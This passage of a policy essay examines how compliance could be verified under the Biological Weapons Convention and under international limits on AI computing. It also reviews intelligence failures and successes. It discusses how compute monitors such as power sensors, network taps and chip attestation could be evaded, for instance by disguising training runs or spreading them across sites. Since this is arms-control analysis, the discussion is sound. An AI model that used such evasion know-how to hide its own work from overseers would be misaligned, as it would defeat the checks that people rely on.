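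UN teams have used the mechanism for chemical allegations, most recently in Syria in 2013, but never for a biological one. In Syria they confirmed that someone had used sarin, a nerve agent, but their mandate did not allow them to say who. A team also needs the consent of the country it wants to enter, and a biological team might arrive weeks after the first infections, when much of the evidence had gone. Above all, the mechanism covers only the use of weapons. The Secretary-General can investigate a suspected release, and perhaps gather evidence that helps others identify the culprit, but he cannot send a team to a laboratory suspected of hiding a secret programme.

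A state that suspects another of having a biological weapons programme can complain to the Security Council under Article VI of the BWC. Only Russia has done so. In 2022 it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that a few individual delegates at the August 2026 BWC talks were wondering whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Its author, Richard Guthrie, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Building on that protocol could help investigate attacks but would do little about programmes that have not yet led to one.

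### The AI system that Trump announced

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had opposed a verification system for more than two decades. In October, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation.

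The fullest official explanation so far came on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime meeting in Geneva. The official flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) records that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several possible uses for AI.

- AI could improve the BWC's yearly returns and help governments to fill them in. This would save officials time, but would detect nothing that a government chose to leave out.
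- It could flag potentially problematic research and monitor supply chains. These uses might help to find a programme.
- It could help to detect a biological incident early, which means finding a release.
- It could improve investigations, including attribution, and so help to find a culprit.
- It could improve the screening of DNA orders, which is mainly a way of preventing misuse.

DiNanno said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he called for effective verification at the end of his speech. American officials submitted no working paper, and the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would establish that the system worked. The Trench, whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the American delegation was still raising questions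 about the words "legally-binding" in a draft text on verification.

Others think the details matter less than the change in Washington's attitude. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges BWC members to use the political opening instead of analysing the proposal. NTI, an American non-profit, had already called for a new review of methods in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (2025), and says it is pursuing a pilot project on using AI to find signs of illicit work.

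If the screen in the invented example caught 90% of the illicit laboratories, and half of its flags were to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 4.5 of the 9,995 innocent ones, or one in 2,200. Showing that the error rate was this low would take reliable records on thousands of laboratories. There are also few examples of illicit programmes to train a system on. Governments kept the known ones secret, and most date from before modern biotechnology. Much biological data is also proprietary, restricted or of uneven quality, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

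AI might still be useful at a lower standard, by reducing the number of documents an analyst has to read. It could translate the yearly returns and compare them with scientific papers and trade records, which few people do now. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* takes this view, but points out that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, also considers distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no participant can alter unnoticed, though they could not show that a laboratory's original entries were true.

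A system "that everyone can trust" also has to satisfy the countries accused on its evidence. Neither Russia nor the United States is likely to accept a finding from the other's AI model if it cannot inspect the training data. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that legitimacy would depend on international standards and outside auditing, and that people must still make the final judgement about compliance.

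### Reading genetic sequences

Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in sewage, nasal swabs from travellers or waste water from aircraft. Most laboratory tests detect one known pathogen, but sequencing everything in a sample can reveal a pathogen nobody thought to test for, including an engineered virus.

How early this works depends partly on money. Suppose an infection doubles every d days and its share of the genetic material in sewage grows at the same rate. Sequencing k times as much material then brings detection forward by about

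d × log₂ k days

If an outbreak doubles every five days, ten times as much sequencing detects it about 17 days earlier, which is the time it takes to grow tenfold. Each further tenfold increase in sequencing gains another 17 days but costs ten times as much, which limits how much sequencing is worth doing.

This kind of surveillance detects a release, but not a programme whose biological agents have stayed inside the laboratory, and finding a new virus does not show that anyone spread it on purpose. Its great advantage is that a country can run it without accusing anyone, for the sake of its own public health. It is just as useful against a natural epidemic.

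Sequencing could also help inspectors look for a weapons programme. A paper published by NTI (2022) recommends portable sequencers as one layer of a verification system. Inspectors could identify organisms on the spot instead of sending samples abroad, but a full sequence would also reveal a company's valuable strains. To prevent this, the machine could report only matches with an agreed list of dangerous agents, though VEREX found such a list hard to write. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that lists may not be enough, because scientists may be able to make a harmless organism dangerous. It proposes watching for wider signs of weapons work in disease patterns, the environment, intelligence and medical facilities.

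### Tracing an engineered organism to its maker

Biologists who design a piece of DNA make many choices that hardly affect how it works, and laboratories develop habits in how they make them. Genetic attribution uses software to try to identify the laboratory from those habits, much as a scholar might identify the author of an unsigned letter by its style.

The best-known test was a public competition in 2020. Teams trained software on tens of thousands of plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a non-profit collection. The software then had to identify which of more than 1,300 laboratories each new plasmid came from. The winning entry's first guess was right about 82% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the correct laboratory about 95% of the time. An early program published in 2018 was right with its first guess about 48% of the time on a similar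 task.

These results are impressive, but an investigation would be harder. In the competition, the real designer was always among the candidates. If there were a one-in-three chance that the real designer had never deposited anything, the first guess would be right only about 55% of the time (0.82 × 2/3). The competition also used ordinary research plasmids, whose designers weren't trying to avoid recognition. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could design agents that existing methods fail to trace. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) reports that the commission has called for more investment in attribution.

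Even when genetic attribution is correct, it identifies the designer, who may not be the attacker. Addgene distributes plasmids to other laboratories, so hundreds of people may hold the same design. The method also cannot identify an attacker who used a natural strain. Investigators should therefore treat its results as leads. They might use them to choose which ten laboratories to visit first, or to help clear one that a government has accused unfairly. Nobody should threaten retaliation based on genetic attribution alone. Sequences also cannot always establish where an outbreak began, as the dispute over COVID-19's origin shows.

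### Useful confidence or false assurance?

Supporters of verification rarely claim that it could be certain. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London describes it as a way to build confidence, using declarations, consultation and, where necessary, visits. Her *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025) cites a recent study by King's and VERTIC, a British organisation that works on verification. The study found that microbial forensics, remote sensing and open-source analysis can all help, but that no single measure can ensure compliance, as VEREX had concluded more than thirty years earlier. The hope in the NTI paper is that several layers together would make a secret violation harder to carry out.

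Critics reply that partial confidence can be worse than none, because a government that has passed an inspection can point to it while continuing its weapons work. The United States (2021) told BWC members that it had re-examined the protocol and that a binding system must give "reasonable confidence" that states were obeying the ban. It believed a protocol could not do that. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted more flexibility and asked members to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" (Sullivan, 2021, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*).

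Some arithmetic shows what they are disagreeing about. Let q be the chance, before a visit, that a site is illicit, and m the share of illicit sites that inspectors miss. If they find nothing, the chance that the site is illicit falls to

(q × m) ÷ (q × m + 1 − q)

If the suspected chance of a violation is 20%, a clean visit lowers it to about 2% when inspectors miss one violation in ten, to 11% when they miss half, and only to 18% when they miss nine in ten. As long as inspectors don't accuse the innocent, a clean result never justifies more suspicion, and it gives false assurance only to someone who underestimates the miss rate. Al Hakam is a warning, since inspectors saw the plant in 1991 and it kept running. But nobody knows the miss rate of a modern inspection, and both sides have argued for decades without measuring it.

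Governments could test how reliably inspectors detect violations by staging some at volunteer laboratories. A staged violation might be false records, or a harmless microbe in amounts that the laboratory's declared work could not explain. Inspectors would visit without knowing which laboratories had staged violations, and referees would count the violations they missed, the honest laboratories they accused and the commercial secrets they learned. Eighty visits would be enough for a first estimate. If inspectors found 18 of 20 staged violations, the true detection rate would probably be between 68% and 99%. If they accused none of 60 honest laboratories, the false alarm rate would probably be below 5%.

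A real weapons programme would hide its work more carefully than any volunteer, so the trial would make inspectors look better than they are. If they missed most staged violations even in this easier test, Mahley's argument would be very hard to answer. If they did well, they might still miss a determined cheat, but critics could no longer assume that biology makes inspection pointless. The same exercise could test AI tools, if the organisers hid a fictional programme in a large set of real trade records and publications and then published every tool's errors.

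Lentzos wants states to practise verification techniques in the field, and NTI has proposed a review, "VEREX 2.0". Either could include such a trial. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, notes that forensic and open-source methods may now be available that did not exist when the protocol talks ended, so the old results would need repeating anyway. The US government could also publish the study that Mahley relied on in 2001, with any necessary redactions. Publishing it would cost far less than eighty inspections.

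## Can compliance with limits on AI be checked?

Inspectors can count the chips in an AI data centre, which gives them an advantage over inspectors looking for biological weapons. But the count doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a banned model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Computing leaves no material to sample, so inspectors can check the work afterwards only if someone recorded it as it happened.

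Baker and colleagues break their division between declared and undeclared activity into four checks, two on each side.

1. The declaration is accurate. For example, the declared code and data really did produce the declared model.
2. The declared work follows the rules. A model might have to pass a safety test before release.
3. Known data centres are not running other large jobs.
4. No large data centre is missing from the declarations.

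A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four, so perfect monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can hide another site. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on large-scale computing, three relying on devices and three on people. In principle each layer can do all the checking on its own, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat.

### Security features inside the chips

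An AI chip can produce evidence of its own work. A feature called secure boot prevents the chip from starting with anything except approved basic software. That software could issue a signed certificate for every job, identifying the code and data used and the model produced. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so nobody can forge it without extracting the key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the operator the test questions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

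This layer gives the most detailed view of the work, but it needs chips that can resist tampering by a government that controls the building and perhaps the factory that made them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Some flaws are in the circuits themselves and can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips will be secure enough.

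Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computer did a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the calculation. For a model with a billion parameters, a full proof can take hundreds of seconds per question. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut this from minutes to milliseconds by checking a random sample of the steps. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that statistical checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees than full proofs. Both methods can show that a declared model produced a particular answer, but not what the operator did with the rest of its chips.

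### Taps on the network cables

The second layer uses separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between servers. Inspectors then check whether the traffic fits the declared job. The strongest version would monitor every link between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign their hardware to allow this, because they build the fastest links into the same proprietary package as the chips. Inspectors would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

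*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps somewhere easier, on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device there would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they learn no secrets. Later they pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the work. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let the operator see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

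If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. If only one in 100,000 is false, it would take about 320,000 checks to have the same chance.

This design makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it does not directly stop the work. A model that stays in the building would need other checks, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying it out. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but no working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so cost should not be a barrier to building one.

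### Power sensors and compute accounting

Sensors outside the chips can record electric current, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing a site did, then subtract what the declared jobs used and see how much is left. They rerun random parts of the declared jobs to confirm that they are genuine, using a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and run the machines, and the operator controls what information leaves.

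The arithmetic shows how accurate the estimate has to be. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the inspectors' measurements could be wrong by 5%, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP may be unaccounted for. That is as much computation as 500 of the chips would do running for the whole period. The table compares this amount with the limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

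| Limit in the MIRI draft | FLOP | Size of the remainder | Error needed to keep the remainder below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training needs approval | 10²² | 160 times the limit | 0.03% |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 16 times the limit | 0.3% |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 1.6 times the limit | 3.2% |

So an error that sounds small could hide a banned training run at one medium-sized site, and a country may have dozens of sites. Compute accounting works much better for looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 600 times the remainder.

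The 40% efficiency figure is also open to dispute. An operator that declares 40% but achieves 50% gains 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times MIRI's limit for a new model. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast each job should run on that hardware and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The most precise version would need a sensor for nearly every chip, and Nvidia expected to ship up to two million H100s in 2024 alone.

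Earlier studies had identified jobs on supercomputers from their power use, but assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether such readings could also be used to detect disguised training. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model. His software learned the pattern of permitted work, in this case answering questions and sitting idle, and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

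That false-alarm rate, though excellent for one chip, would be a problem in a data centre. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because training a large model would set off alarms on many chips at once, but Kimpson had only one chip and could not test this.

His method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When he left out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But if an operator corrupted the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors can expose some, but not all, of these failures by giving the monitor work they know is training, so they would have to control the chips while making the recordings.

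Two other tests from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used software that had learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises that were not in the examples, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of their loss with a second test. Neither these studies nor Kimpson's tested the sensors against a government that had studied the detector and could adjust its disguise.

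### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A frontier model takes many people to build. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. The last three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping so many people quiet.

A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. They could report a false declaration anonymously, perhaps for a reward. The programme needs legal protection for employees and an agreed limit on what they may disclose, to prevent the theft of trade secrets. Inspectors would also interview staff, asking a narrow set of agreed questions and looking for inconsistent answers. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for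 this purpose, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence is the sixth layer. A country with a small intelligence service could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to catch the other breaking the limits, though secret evidence may not persuade that country.

States could use all three layers soon, because none depends on new technology. Nobody knows how reliable the layers are. If each of 287 insiders had an independent 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. For a hand-picked group of 20, it would be 18%, and its members would probably be less willing to talk than average.

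Insiders also make the devices harder to defeat, because someone who wants to alter a chip's design in secret needs several approvals at the manufacturer, and each person who signs could become a witness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could go into data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These inspections would establish where the chips are, but governments may find them harder to accept than sensors.

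### Which agreements are checkable, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | At once | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
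| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The important change is in the row on data centres, which covers most proposed limits on frontier AI. That change depends on special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and on a data centre that both sides have checked, where they can run confidential tests on each other's models. Limits on weapons remain difficult to check because weapons move around and armed forces will not reveal how theirs work.

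Harack and colleagues reached these judgements on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty would have to cover even the secret work of armies and spy agencies. Their optimism is about what effort could achieve, but Baker and colleagues could point to only $4.1 million in grants for one of the main hardware approaches in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million expected for related work in 2025. Kimpson's single chip and Cankaya's specification are far from equipment installed in every large data centre.

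Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, starts with 24 tools that the IAEA already uses to judge states' nuclear programmes. She considers whether each has a counterpart in AI, how hard the counterpart would be to build, how long that would take and who would have to cooperate. She rates her three main examples differently.

- High: a database of public information. The agency's own system gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. A research group could build an AI version, with model releases, patents and chip shipments, without asking anyone's permission.
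- Medium: voluntary reports. States tell the agency more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies could similarly publish more about incidents and outside audits, but only if they wanted to.
- Low: a complete inventory. Nuclear operators list all the material at a site. Data centre operators could list every chip and server, but no international body has the power to make them.

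The easiest of the three tools reveals the least about secret work. The inventory is the most useful, since compute accounting has to start from a list of chips. Krawec's low rating for the inventory is compatible with the Oxford report's "yes" because she asks what somebody could do soon with existing institutions, while Harack and colleagues ask what determined governments could do in five years. On both accounts, the system can work only if a government wants it.

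Nuclear inspectors compare the material that came in and went out with what is still there. The same method can show that chips are missing but not what the remaining chips did, and nuclear safeguards offer no precedent for checking that. Krawec's more useful lesson is that the agency compares a state's reports with its own inspections and outside information to look for contradictions.

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

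Large data centres are hard to hide because they turn so much electricity into heat. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for power and cooling. The last column gives the calculated time each site would need to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit, using H100s at 40% efficiency.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
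|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can also reveal data centres, because they draw a steady load day and night while most businesses use less at night, but the records are also less useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of those. Cryptocurrency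 mines and cold stores also draw a steady load, so inspectors would still have to find out what a suspicious building contains.

Data on chip supply also help to estimate how large a hidden site could be. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular facilities, but it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, but it is a hundred times the size that satellites can usually find.

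Cloud companies could report who rents their chips, much as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this would miss owners who use their own chips, because they don't go through an intermediary. Staff are another source of information, since the builders, electricians and engineers who work on a site know it exists. A small site needs fewer of them and attracts less attention.

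Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. If a government does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. Their lower figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. MIRI gives a similar estimate for intelligence services, which it thinks could probably find 10,000 chips but might not find 1,000.

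These sizes are adequate for checking some limits but not others. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in three days, so a ban at that level has to rely on tracking chips from the factory rather than finding buildings. The same site would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and a site of 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. This looser limit is therefore far easier to check, but it would permit training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI considers safe.

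### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then two years from now the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP left over in the accounting example would accomplish as much as 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP does today. Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but then they would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do.

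Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if countries stop developing frontier AI but the supply of computing keeps growing, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone else stopped. The others then have less time to discover it and respond.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They want checks to concentrate on the most capable systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the ability spreads. Limits on making chips, or on compute-intensive research into algorithms, could give them more time. This is a good approach for an agreement meant to last a few years. A ban meant to last for decades would also need to control research by small teams, and none of the six layers is much use for that.

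Developers could evade a rule that exempts small sites by spreading training over many of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They suggest limiting how much data can leave each group of chips, because sites training one model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. A full update to a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a page of text for a customer is a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections and a slow external one, and still answer customers' questions normally. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code to check the limit. But researchers are learning to train with smaller exchanges, so the limit would have to be well below what joint training needs today.

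Another reply is to track chips instead of buildings. A scattered project needs as many chips as a concentrated one, and they come from the same few suppliers. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require. Tracking works well for new chips but less well for the millions that companies bought before anyone kept a register. It also assumes that training requires specialised hardware. If thousands of ordinary consumer machines could train a dangerous model together, the device-based layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe would miss it, and verification would have to rely on people who might reveal the project.

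### Fewer witnesses, and rules that miss the danger

AI systems are taking over more of the work of AI engineers, so a future violation may need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues argue that it would still need leaders and someone to build and maintain the data centre. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but they would be another potential witness. Scher and Thiergart think such models could probably be built at present levels of ability, given a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult to build when systems are much more capable. It would be unwise to rely on such models in a treaty about systems that people may not be able to control.

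Automation could help the inspectors too. An AI auditor could examine a rival's code in a trusted cluster and investigate anything odd. Its memory could then be erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. But both governments would have to trust the auditor, so they would need to verify that model too. Automation probably weakens the human layers sooner than it strengthens the technical ones, which is a reason to start building verification devices while large teams still exist.

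Even perfect checks would be of little use if the rules did not limit what is dangerous. The number of operations in a training run is easy to measure, but a small model can do harm in a specialised field such as weapons design, and a large one may be safe. Baker and colleagues' methods might not detect a few copies of a dangerous model running on a small number of chips. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to require a safety case, a developer's full argument that a system is safe, but they think the science is too immature for anyone to judge one, so they use limits on training mainly as a stand-in.

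The usual reply is to set cautious limits and revise them as tests improve. Governments could also write rules about a model's measured abilities, since a trusted cluster can run almost any test they agree on. Such rules would target the danger more directly, but they require tests that a model or its developer cannot easily game. If no good test exists, inspectors may be able to verify compliance with a rule that does not make anyone safer.

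### Tests that would show a layer is ready

Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes, testing them in pilot projects, and then inviting the best available attackers to try to break them before manufacturing them in quantity. They do not set pass marks, but the calculations above suggest some.

- Chip features: independent specialists, with unlimited physical access to the chips for several months, fail to extract a key or forge a certificate.
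- Network taps: a device runs on a busy data centre's cables without slowing customers' work. Engineers from rival countries inspect it, and neither team finds a way to leak secrets through it.
- Power sensors: a blind trial covers thousands of chips and many kinds of model, and the attackers may study the detector first. The total has to come within 3% of the truth to enforce MIRI's limit on new models.
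- Whistleblowers and interviews: a volunteer company gives a small team a harmless secret project, and inspectors who don't know which team has it try to find out.
- National intelligence: analysts list every data centre above a certain size in a friendly country, which then compares the list with its own electricity and tax records.

A few successes in any of these trials would prove little. If inspectors caught all of 300 independent staged violations, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 99% of similar ones. Kimpson's test used 188 bursts of training, but they all ran on the same chip on the same day.

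Governments can start testing ways to verify compliance before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes practising on exported chips. The United States already wants to know who has these chips and how they are used. The paper rates video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of the computing that cloud companies rent out as novel. Customers who want American chips have a reason to cooperate with such checks, but a rival government does not. Success with customers would therefore show that the equipment works, but not that it can withstand a state trying to defeat it.

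## How well has intelligence detected hidden programmes?

Inspectors in both fields would need national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, and those agencies have a poor record in biology. Western agencies suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme without learning how large it was. They missed most of al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan, and the United States later described an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

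### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work after it signed the BWC. From the mid-1970s, much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Former insiders and historians have estimated that the whole programme employed roughly 60,000 people at its height, including many support staff.

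In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Émigrés' accounts reached the West within months, and American analysts suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. When the US government asked about the outbreak in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and livestock had died too. Some independent American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it might be true. Soviet doctors presented it again on a visit to the United States in 1988.

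Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had meanwhile hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Their material indicated that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, which tainted meat would not explain. In May 1992 President Yeltsin said that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then visited the city, plotted where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team's findings, published in 1994, proved that the analysts of 1980 had been right.

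The US government first accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC in a formal report to Congress in January 1984, according to the State Department (2025). The government was right that a programme existed but had little idea of its size. Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described a programme that was, by the usual account, about ten times as large as Western agencies had supposed. Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, after Yeltsin's admission that April, and independently confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

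In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in south-east Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". The accusation has not held up well. Several laboratories could not find the toxins in samples, and Meselson and others concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme does not prove that it carried out the alleged attacks, but the US government never withdrew the accusation.

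Soviet officials also misjudged the United States. Alibekov wrote that until he toured American sites, he had believed the country still had a secret weapons programme. That belief helped Soviet scientists justify their work, so poor intelligence in Moscow may have helped sustain the largest known violation of the treaty.

### Al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan

Before 2001 American agencies suspected al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons, but they did not know how ambitious its efforts were, according to *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, from the WMD Commission's report. The group had recruited trained scientists and set up laboratory space, and had been working for about two years before the attacks of September 2001. American forces and journalists found documents and equipment after the invasion of Afghanistan that autumn. As far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never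 produced a usable biological weapon.

One of the documents was a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group had become interested in such weapons after its enemies kept remarking on how easy they were to make. The Commission thought agencies could have learned much about the programme from public or government sources, though it kept its examples classified. A senior CIA official told the Commission that the agency knew no more about biological threats than it had five years earlier, and that "five years from now we will know even less".

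### Iraq in October 2002

In October 2002 American agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. In its main report, published in autumn 2004, the group said it had found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new programme, or done work specific to biological weapons for military purposes, after 1996.

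The estimate relied heavily on one informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had claimed asylum in Germany in 1999 and whom American officials called Curveball. He said Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. German officers questioned him and passed on about a hundred reports, but American intelligence officers did not question him before the war. Another source seemed to corroborate his account, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already judged that source a fabricator. Its warning did not reach everyone who used the source's report. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied.

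Some evidence against him was available before the war. Satellite pictures of the site he described showed a wall across the path that trucks would have had to take. Analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary, or a deception. In the spring of 2003 American forces found two trailers with tanks and pipes, and the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency announced that these were mobile weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

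Iraq had lied to UN inspectors for years, and they had exposed its real programme in 1995, so the suspicion was reasonable. But the analysts were wrong to treat that history, together with ambiguous equipment and a source they had not met, as grounds for high confidence.

### A hidden plant near Qom

Intelligence did much better with Fordow, an underground Iranian plant near the city of Qom, built to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials later said that they and their allies had followed its construction for several years. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant, apparently because it had learned that other countries knew about it. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant publicly four days later, and IAEA inspectors visited in late October. They found that construction was well advanced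 but no centrifuges had been installed.

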